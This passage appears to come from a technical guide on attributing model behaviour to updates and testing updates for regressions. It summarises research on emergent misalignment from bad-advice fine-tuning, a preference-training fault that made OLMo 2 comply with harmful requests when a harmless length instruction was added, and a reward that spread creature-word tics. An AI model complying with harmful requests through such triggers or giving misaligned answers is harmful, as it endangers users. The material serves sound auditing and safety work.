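Once the operator has ruled out serving faults, the most direct test is to replay the same prompts with and without the suspect update, changing nothing else. This is easy if the update is a separate adapter or a set of saved rows. The operator needs the full input for each request, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool results, and should run each prompt several times on each version.

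It is a mistake to compare the new runs with the original complaints. People complain about bad answers, so every saved answer is bad, including those that were just bad luck. If the model invents a clause in 15% of its answers, 85% of the reruns will look fine even though nothing has changed. The operator should rerun both versions and compare their rates. About 85 answers from each version are enough to tell a rate of 15% from one of 3%, but telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,100. (These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

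When many updates could have caused the change, the operator can run a binary search over the saved checkpoints. A release every five hours means about 34 updates a week. The operator first tests a checkpoint from the middle of the week. If the behaviour is already common, the search continues in the first half of the week, and otherwise in the second half. Repeating this narrows the search to a single update in at most six tests. The operator must have kept the week's checkpoints, which take up about 540 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter.

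A binary search through the checkpoints works well if the behaviour appeared suddenly and stayed. If it instead rose from 2% to 15% over 26 updates, by half a point each time, a search for the first checkpoint above 8% still returns one update, even though that update contributed no more than the other 25. Errors also accumulate, so if each test has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong half, six tests have about a one-in-four chance of at least one error. The operator can guard against both problems by using many more samples to test the checkpoints just before and after the suspect update, as well as a few other checkpoints from that week.

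### Dividing the blame between two updates

Suppose A and B are separate adapters, so the operator can test all four combinations on the same contract questions.

| Updates switched on | Answers that cite an invented clause |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 3% |
| B only | 4% |
| Both | 15% |

If the operator applies update A and then update B, A adds 1 point and B adds 12. If B is applied first, it adds 2 points and A adds 11. An operator searching through the checkpoints would therefore blame whichever update came last.

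If the two effects added up, the rate with both updates would be 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. The actual rate is 15%, so the interaction is 10 points. The actual rate is also well above the 6% or so expected if each update multiplied the odds by the same factor as it does alone. With 1,000 answers per combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.5 points, so an effect this large would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

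Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total by averaging each update's contribution over every possible order. A gets (1 + 11)/2 = 6 points and B gets (12 + 2)/2 = 7, which add up to the full rise of 13. Each update is charged with its own effect plus half of the interaction. For a set $N$ of $n$ updates, the value of update $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

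Here $v(S)$ is how often the behaviour occurs when only the updates in $S$ are switched on, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those updates come before $i$. Ten updates have 1,024 combinations, but 34 have about 17 billion, which is too many to test, so in practice the operator would average over a random sample of orders.

Shapley values are a fair way to decide which team should test more carefully next time, but a poor guide to which update to withdraw. Removing A would leave a rate of 4%, not the 9% you would get by subtracting A's value of 6. Withdrawing either update solves most of the problem here, so the operator can keep the more useful one and retrain the other with contract questions among its anchor prompts.

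### When later updates build on earlier ones

These calculations assume that the operator can switch off one update without affecting the other. If the operator trained B on top of A, subtracting A's weights can give a misleading result.

Suppose the strength of a behaviour depends on one parameter, which starts at 0, and the training data for updates A and B both push it towards 5. Training on A's data stops at 3, and training on B's data then takes it to 5. If the operator had never made update A, training on B's data would have taken the parameter from 0 to 5, and the behaviour would be just as strong. But subtracting A's change from the final value leaves 2, which suggests that A caused most of the behaviour.

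Retraining gives a better answer. The operator goes back to the checkpoint before A, skips A and trains B again. For updates as small as Usama and Qadir's, this takes minutes. If thirty later updates build on the suspect one, the operator has to repeat all thirty. It is better to repeat them with several random seeds, because two training runs on the same data can differ.

Even then, some of A's influence may remain. B's training data may include answers written by a model that already had A, or users' reactions to those answers. The operator can generate new answers without A, but can't find out how users would have reacted to them.

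### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a harmless habit that spread partly through training data.

OpenAI first clearly saw the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include the two words in the check. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

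The first useful clue was that the goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI also found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the case as an example of how training one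 trait can change another that seems unrelated.

OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were used for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

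OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

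Retiring the personality tested only the effect of the prompt, and a company that stopped there might have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, a test that would give the strongest evidence that the reward started the habit. The explanation is still convincing, because the reward directly favoured the words, which then appeared in the next model's training data.

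### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin". Invented contract clauses have no such keyword, so the operator needs another way to score training examples. An influence function estimates how much a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give it in this form, with $b$ for the behaviour:

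$$\frac{db}{dw_m} = -\nabla b(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$$

- $b$ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer with an invented clause.
- $w_m$ is the weight of training example $z_m$ in the total loss.
- $\nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$ is the gradient of that example's loss, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises it fastest.
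- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
- $\nabla b(\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the behaviour, which measures how it responds to a small change in each parameter.

The formula follows from the fact that the gradient of the total loss is zero at the trained parameters $\theta^*$. Giving example $m$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\nabla\ell$ to that gradient, so the minimum moves by a $\delta$ that makes the gradient zero again. For a small move, this means $H\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell = 0$, or $\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. Multiplying $\delta$ by $\nabla b$ gives the change in behaviour.

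Suppose a model has one parameter, with $\nabla\ell = -1$, $H = 4$ and $\nabla b = 2$. The influence is 0.5, so an extra weight of 0.1 raises $b$ by about 0.05. If the other examples constrained the parameter more tightly, so that $H$ were 40, the influence would be a tenth as large.

Several of the assumptions fail for large models:

- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Paulo and colleagues, for example, went through their data only once.
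- The Hessian is enormous. For an adapter with 10 million parameters, it has 100 trillion entries. Researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which works with much smaller matrices for each layer.
- The formula describes tiny changes in weight, but the operator wants to know what happens if they remove an example, or a thousand of them. If two examples teach the same thing, removing either may change little and removing both a lot.
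- The order of the examples does not appear in the formula, although it can affect the result of training.

A method that needs less compute leaves out the Hessian and scores each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the behaviour's gradient. The best test of any such score is to retrain without the highest-scoring examples and compare the resulting model with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

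Paulo and colleagues ran this test on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, training a rank-32 adapter on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The training caused emergent misalignment, meaning that the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to careers. They retrained the adapter 12 times for each condition, with different starting values and data orders.

| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
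|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Every example was bad advice, but some contributed much more than others, and the classifier (WildGuard) detected only part of the difference. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data gave a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Some of this gap may reflect how well the model learned the task itself, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers about careers, from about 95% to just under 80%.

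Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate by only 5 points, so there may be no small set of examples that caused the behaviour. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so an operator who computes them on a smaller model will lose some accuracy.

### A fault in a published training set

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The final model complied with about 7.6% of harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It refused nearly all of the same requests without the addition. Before preference training, the model almost never complied with either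 version.

Their method compares activations, the vectors inside the model, instead of gradients:

1. Take 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour. Run a harmful answer and a harmless one for each prompt through the earlier model, and subtract the average activations. The mean of these 150 differences is the behaviour's direction.
2. For each training pair, run the preferred and rejected answers through the same model and subtract in the same way.
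3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the behaviour's direction.

In many of the top pairs, the request was harmful, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top pairs or swapped their labels so that the refusal became the preferred answer, then repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers and the cost of ranking the whole dataset.

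| Ranking method | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 6.8 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradient similarity | $320 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | $500 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Activation differences | $30 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Activation differences took the least compute and worked best for large removals, while gradients and toxicity ratings worked better for small ones. The smaller gaps between methods may not mean much. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.2% and removing 30,000 gave 6.7%, so results seem to vary by a point or more between retraining runs. The reported error margins cover only the choice of test prompts. Swapping random pairs also reduced harmful answers, which suggests that part of the benefit of swapping came from disturbing the training in general. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered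 scores on a maths test by about 4 points with every method except gradient similarity, which lowered them by 3. Removing pairs did not measurably lower scores.

The preference data came from 20 language models, and a few supplied far more than their share of the top-ranked answers. Removing all data from the worst four models, chosen with a variant of the activation method, reduced harmful answers to 1.2%. An operator who records where each training example came from can try removing whole sources before scoring individual examples.

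Developers can also use the method to look for behaviours that nobody has reported. Xiao and Aranguri compared 350 ordinary prompts with 350 training pairs and grouped those with similar patterns. One group contained the harmful requests, while others showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold and to reply at length to short greetings. People still had to decide which groups mattered. All of this evidence comes from one family of models, and the retraining tests covered only one behaviour.

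*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, provides independent support. It removed the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. In one setting, removing the examples picked by gradient-based attribution improved safety more than removing those picked by the safety classifier WildGuard.

### Comparing activations before and after an update

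An operator without access to the training data, for example because the update is an adapter from another company, can compare the model's activations on the same text before and after the update. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the samples. These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

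Researchers read the differences in two ways. One method inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model convert it into likely words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". The other method adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. With this method, a model that had been trained to love cats using only lists of numbers responded to a request for a joke about a barista with a joke about "cozy cat coffee".

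To test this objectively, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Using the results and five questions to the model, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with the results earned high marks on them for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

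The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, in two of three models, better on ordinary text.

Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced the traces, and when the amounts were equal, the agent failed. General chat training left little or no trace. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that an update did nothing else, especially if its training included replay. The researchers could also still see narrow training when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training. When two checkpoints are far apart, the clearest trace may come from a narrow update unrelated to the complaint.

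### Crosscoders and their artefacts

An average difference gives one direction per position, but an update may change many things at once. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a small network, trained on the activations of both models, that learns a dictionary of directions called latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, such as refusal or false information. For an input $x$, it approximates the two models' activations as

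$$\tilde h_0(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\,0} + c_0, \qquad \tilde h_1(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\,1} + c_1$$

The strength $f_j(x)$ of latent $j$ is the same for both models and is zero for most latents. The vectors $d_j^{\,0}$ and $d_j^{\,1}$ are the latent's directions in the old and new models, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. If $d_j^{\,0}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{\,1}$ is not, the latent's concept appears to be new.

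Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The usual crosscoder identified 3,176 latents as unique to the chat model, but most of them were not, for two reasons:

- **Complete shrinkage.** Training penalises the lengths of the vectors. If a concept is weak in the old model, the penalty can push its vector to zero, although the concept is there.
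- **Latent decoupling.** The old model's version of a concept can end up spread over several other latents, so that the single latent for it in the new model looks unique.

Replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, largely removed both problems. To check that the remaining latents mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding the top half of the 3,176 latents ranked as most specific to the chat model reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50% over the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%.

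Over full replies, even the improved crosscoder failed to reproduce a part of the activations that contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new situations, and an update may well change behaviour by changing when the model uses old concepts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models of different designs, presents the method as a first step that needs checking by other means.

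Small updates cause another problem. A crosscoder learns to reproduce activations as a whole, and a narrow update changes them so little that training spends nearly all the latents on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss for errors in the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h_1 - h_0) - (D_1 - D_0)\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

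Here $D_0$ and $D_1$ contain the two models' vectors for the 80% of latents reserved for differences, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of those latents, so the other 20% can't contribute to this term. The training text includes both models' replies to the same prompts, which makes the differences easier to detect.

Researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they added or subtracted the three latents that seemed most specific to the update while the model generated text. In every setting, the method found latents that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects.

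However, the new method only matched the much simpler approach of using activation differences, and it needed about 200 million tokens of training for each pair of models. Averaging the activation differences seems more practical for a frequent series of narrow updates, while a crosscoder is more useful when a large update may have changed many things.

### Reading the weight difference directly

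The operator can also examine the weight change directly. A rank-1 adapter adds $ba^\top$ to a matrix, which adds the correction $(a^\top x)\,b$ to the output for an input vector $x$. Running ordinary prompts and sorting them by $a^\top x$ shows which inputs activate the adapter most. Multiplying $b$ by the model's output table gives a rough list of the tokens that the correction makes more likely. This list is more reliable for late layers, because later layers can transform what an early layer adds. For a higher-rank adapter or a fully fine-tuned matrix, the operator can first break the change into separate directions and start with the strongest. ROME edits and row-level updates need less searching, because the operator can locate the changed matrix or rows directly.

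The operator still has to test any suspicious direction by weakening it, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did with LoRA's intruder dimensions. In the contract example, the operator could weaken one direction at a time in update B and recount the invented clauses. If weakening one direction brings the rate from 15% back to about 3% and leaves the confident tone intact, the operator has found a likely cause and possibly a repair.

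## Checking for regressions before release

Before release, the operator can run the updated model and the current one on the same inputs and compare their answers. This is faster and takes less work than tracing a fault to one of many updates after users have encountered it. The operator has to check that nothing got worse and that the update had its intended effect.

### What a net score hides

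Suppose an operator tests the deployed model and the updated model on 1,000 prompts with known answers. The deployed model gets 800 right. The updated model gets 40 of those wrong but gets 45 of the other 200 right, so accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.5%. Accuracy alone shows a small improvement, although 85 answers (8.5%) have switched between right and wrong.

The 40 answers that went from right to wrong are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all test inputs, which is 4.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives 5.0%, so published rates are not always comparable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures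 the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here that is 40 out of 195, so the old model was right on about a fifth of the inputs the candidate gets wrong.

Churn is the share of inputs on which the model's answer changes at all. If the model's answers to another 30 prompts changed from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, churn would be 11.5%. Leakage is churn outside the declared scope.

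McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the answers that switched. If the update made no net difference, a switch would be equally likely in either direction. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(45-40)^2}{45+40} = 0.29$$

and it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The test therefore finds no net change, which is a correct answer to a narrow question. If 140 answers had become wrong and 145 right, the statistic would be even smaller (0.09).

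Real updates look much like this example. When Usama and Qadir trained medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the scope changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7–13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. A public fine-tune of Llama for Russian gained 0.3 points on their English questions, where 5.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right.

A negative flip, where the updated model gets wrong a question the old model got right, doesn't always mean the update did real damage. The old model may have been nearly undecided and right by luck, so a small disturbance could have flipped its answer even without the update. Forty flips are few enough for someone to read, and reading them will usually show whether they have something in common.

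### Training updates to cause fewer flips

Researchers first tried to prevent negative flips during training. *Positive-Congruent Training* used distillation, in which the new model is trained partly on the old model's outputs, and gave extra weight to certain examples. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classifiers too. It aimed to improve the model while constraining negative flips to zero or near zero, then relaxed that constraint into a distillation term. Averaging several models also reduced flips. Other methods keep the old model in service. According to the survey in *FlipGuard* (2024), one uses the old model to choose among the new model's candidate answers, and another blends the two models' predictions. These methods need both models at run time, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

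*MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips in language model updates, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The rate exceeded 60% on some tasks, partly because even a slightly lower score on a summary counted as a flip. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall, as is usual with frequent small updates. Training an adapter for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the gain. *FlipGuard* applied constrained training to preference alignment, where it is harder to tell whether an answer got worse.

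*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model that works with images and text decline to answer. The method does not change the answers the model does give, so the only possible regression is the model declining a question it used to answer correctly. A threshold set on held-out images limits how often that happens.

Operators would save time if they knew in advance which correct answers an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested signals that an operator can measure while running the models and found none that worked in every case. This fits Usama and Qadir's results, in which near-ties predicted changes well for medical and legal updates but much less well for the policy update. An operator can test near-ties first but still has to test the rest.

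### Choosing what to test on

A fixed test suite is quick to run and lets developers compare this week's candidate with last month's. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that such suites don't reflect current traffic and become less reliable with repeated use. If developers keep adjusting candidates until they pass, the scores will rise faster than the model improves.

A suite of past failures contains prompts that the model answered badly until an update fixed the problem. The deployed model passes nearly all of them, so the suite can reveal fixes that a new version has lost but hardly any improvements. Each entry should include several wordings of the prompt, since a new version can keep the fix for the original and lose it for a paraphrase.

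Recent live traffic is the best guide to what users will notice, but it doesn't come with correct answers. The operator can still run both models on it and count the decisions that changed. People then need to be paid to judge answers only where the models disagree, which in the example above means 115 answers instead of 1,000.

Important subgroups need their own samples because an average can hide severe damage to a small group. This happened with the anchored edit that changed about 90% of answers about neighbouring subjects. If 1% of requests are in Welsh, a random sample of 2,000 requests contains about 20 Welsh ones. Even if none of those 20 answers changed, the true rate of change in Welsh could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 2%, the operator needs 149 Welsh requests with no changed answers.

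The data for the final test should also be separate from the data used to pick the candidate. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a developer with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the permitted limit. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Testing each at the 0.05% level (5% divided by 100) reduced this to 3.0%. Real candidates resemble one another more than the simulated ones did, so the problem is probably milder in practice. The simplest remedy is to choose one candidate using development data and test only that one on fresh data.

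### Whether the update did its job

An update that does nothing will pass every regression test. Three of the updates that Usama and Qadir certified as low in leakage may have done almost nothing. On new test questions, medical scores changed by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.9 points, which could all be due to chance.

A model's training metric can improve while its test performance gets worse. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths problems, its average reward during training rose from 0.76 to 0.91, but its accuracy on test problems fell by 0.9 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on test problems, but partly because it learned to finish its answers. The share it left incomplete fell from 13.9% before training to about 1% afterwards.

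Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, propose a stricter standard for claims that a model has learned something while in use. They sort the evidence into three levels. At the lowest, the model gets better at predicting the next part of the same text or at doing the same kind of task. At the middle level, the model shows signs of having stored information in its weights or internal state. At the highest, something a user mentioned once changes what the model does later, when the original text is no longer in the prompt. Most of the evidence reported in the 24 papers they classified fell short of the highest level.

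For the edit that makes Patel the head of Acme, their tests would look something like this:

- **Delay.** Ask who leads Acme in a new session, after other updates have followed.
- **Rewording.** Ask in words that the training data didn't use.
- **Locality.** Ask who leads Acme's competitors, and check that those answers haven't changed.
- **Conflicting facts.** Teach the model that Okafor has since replaced Patel, and check that it stops naming Patel.
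- **Use.** Ask for a letter to the head of Acme, without mentioning a name.
- **Explicit memory.** Put the same fact in the prompt or a searchable store, leave the weights alone and repeat the tests.

The last comparison matters most for the decision to release. If a note in a database works as well as the edit, the operator needs some other reason to change the weights, such as privacy, speed or a lack of room in the prompt. If the model receives a stream of updates, the operator should also test a single update on a fresh copy, because the stream's combined effect isn't enough to tell what the model learned from one remark.

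In a small experiment, Song and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3 models of three sizes, for one step on each of a set of invented facts. The loss fell on the sentence that stated the fact and on the correct answer to a question about it, but when the models had to write the answer themselves, they never got it right. This can happen because the correct answer can become more likely and still be less likely than a wrong one. For example, if training raises the probability of the correct answer, "Patel", from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the model still writes "Jones" if that name is more likely. The experiment is evidence against relying on the loss, but because it used only one training step per fact, it is not much evidence about how well adapters can learn facts with more training.

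### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Some of the differences between two models' answers are not caused by the update. Usama and Qadir ran the same weights twice, with requests grouped into different batches, and measured how often the answers changed. This rate, which they call the self-disagreement floor, was 0.71% on Qwen and 0.95% on Llama for letter choices. On 1,000 prompts, an operator should therefore expect about 7 to 10 letter choices to change even if the update has no effect.

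The floor is much higher for longer answers. The table shows what share of the two main models' answers changed. For factual answers and chat, another language model judged whether the substance had changed.

| Type of answer | Unchanged model | Ordinary updates | Anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | 0.7–0.95% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.1–5.2% |
| Final number in a maths problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
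| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Open-ended chat | 11.4–21.4% | 40.3–51.3% | 23.3–35.5% |

The noise comes from rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.01.

The same request can produce different results mainly because the number of requests on a server keeps changing, which changes the batch size. The arithmetic for one user's request can then depend on how many other people are using the service. Many people had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation in a post quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), because a typical pass through a language model usually has no step where that order matters.

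These small differences are more likely to change a long reply, because it has more tokens that could change and each change affects everything after it. If each token had a 0.7% chance of changing, 83% of 256-token replies would differ somewhere. In the chat test, where replies had at most 256 tokens, the wording differed in 82.8% of Qwen's replies and 32.0% of Llama's.

Thinking Machines Lab has released code for batch-invariant inference, which makes each request's result independent of the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, describes 1,000 identical runs that produced 80 different outputs with ordinary code and one with batch-invariant code. It puts the overhead at about 34%. Because these are a vendor's figures, an operator would want to measure the overhead on its own servers.

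Batch-invariant code would remove the noise from comparisons of short answers, but it probably wouldn't be enough for chat. Usama and Qadir also added a tiny random adapter to each model and kept the batches identical. This changed the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's replies and 27.6% of Llama's. Almost any change in the weights, even a meaningless one, can therefore alter long replies, and every real update changes the weights.

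For letter choices, an operator can reduce the noise with less work by separately reporting changes on questions where the top two options are not nearly tied. Nearly all the differences between runs of the unchanged models were on near-ties. On the 92–96% of questions where the gap between the top two options was above a small threshold, the unchanged models' choices differed between runs at most 0.04% of the time, so numerical noise can hardly explain changes on those questions.

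### Knowing when to stop testing

With a release every few hours, the operator wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is good enough, but a standard confidence limit is valid only if the operator fixes the number of inputs in advance and checks the result once. Suppose the operator wants to certify that leakage is at most 2%, with no more than a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks more. If the operator checks after every few inputs and stops at the first good result, a bad update has many chances to pass, and the chance of certifying it can rise above 5%.

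Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage of exactly 2%, which should pass at most 5% of the time. Of these updates, 4.4% passed when the limit was calculated once, after 20,000 inputs, but 33% passed when the same limit was recalculated after every 5 inputs.

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that is hard to push up by luck. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance, and let $q$ be a guess at the true leakage that is lower than $\varepsilon$. The score starts at 1. Each unchanged decision multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1, and each changed decision multiplies it by $q/\varepsilon$, which is less than 1. If the true leakage is exactly $\varepsilon$, the average multiplier is

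$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon} = 1$$

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and plans to stop at 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, since otherwise the game would pay more than 1 on average. If the leakage is above $\varepsilon$, the chance is even lower. The operator can therefore check the score after every input and certify the update as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of certifying it wrongly.

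With $q = 0$ and a tolerance of 2%, each unchanged decision multiplies the score by 1/0.98, so the score passes 20 after 149 unchanged decisions. Practically no valid test can certify an update with fewer inputs. But a single changed decision would permanently reduce this score to zero. Usama and Qadir therefore put half the starting stake on $q = 0$ and spread the rest over nine values between 0 and $\varepsilon$. This test needs 172 inputs if no decisions change, and its score can recover from a few changes.

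A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible leakage rate at once. It gives an upper limit on leakage that the operator can read at any time, without choosing a tolerance beforehand, but it needs a larger sample: 451 inputs if nothing changes.

In the simulation, certifying an update took more inputs as leakage approached the tolerance. Each cell gives the share of updates certified at 2%, followed by the median number of inputs. The smallest input counts are slightly higher than those above because the simulation checked only after every 5 inputs.

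| True leakage | Confidence sequence | One-sided test at 2% | Ordinary limit, checked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% / 455 | 100% / 175 | 100% / 150 |
| 0.5% | 100% / 910 | 100% / 385 | 100% / 240 |
| 1% | 100% / 2,340 | 100% / 1,070 | 100% / 390 |
| 1.5% | 90.8% / 10,350 | 99.1% / 5,310 | 100% / 1,030 |
| 2% (should fail) | 0.05% | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| 2.5% (should fail) | 0% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

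With real updates, none of the ordinary adapters could be certified even at 5%. The six anchored medical, legal and policy adapters were certified at 5% after 200 to 1,750 inputs outside their scopes, and Qwen's policy adapter was certified at 2% after 2,325. These figures include a correction for choosing among four candidates per update.

A busy service receives that many requests within minutes, but the guarantee depends on the test inputs being a random sample of the traffic the model will serve. The first 2,000 requests on a Monday morning are not a random sample of the week's traffic. Drawing from several days of stored requests is safer, if privacy rules allow the operator to keep them.

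### Many updates in a row

The chances of a false certificate add up over a series of updates, just as the permitted leaks do. To keep the total chance of error below 5% however many updates there are, Usama and Qadir allow a chance of error of about 3.0% for the first update, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. Each certificate therefore takes a little more work than the last.

The operator can avoid most of this by keeping the original model and comparing the latest candidate with it directly. In a series of four anchored updates, the actual drift was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama. Adding up the certificates gave upper limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. The sum is looser partly because it counts a decision again each time it changes, even if it changes back.

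Direct comparison with the original model becomes less useful over time. The declared scopes gradually cover more of the traffic, and changes inside them don't count as regressions. The original model's answers also go out of date, so an operator might choose a new reference model every few months, after a full evaluation.

If the operator chose the current model because it passed on a set of stored requests, that set is no longer an independent test of the next candidate. The operator then needs either fresh requests or a severe correction for reusing the old ones. With four candidates per step, the correction divides the permitted error by 4 at the first step and by 256 at the fourth.

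### Testing for harm instead of change

Leakage tests don't ask whether a change was good or bad. Two papers from September 2026 do, using related statistics.

Balachandran's method, DISCERN, tests whether an update has lowered average accuracy by more than a tolerance. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on a smaller share of inputs than the tolerance, the updated model passes without anyone judging its answers. Otherwise, people judge a random sample of the disagreements.

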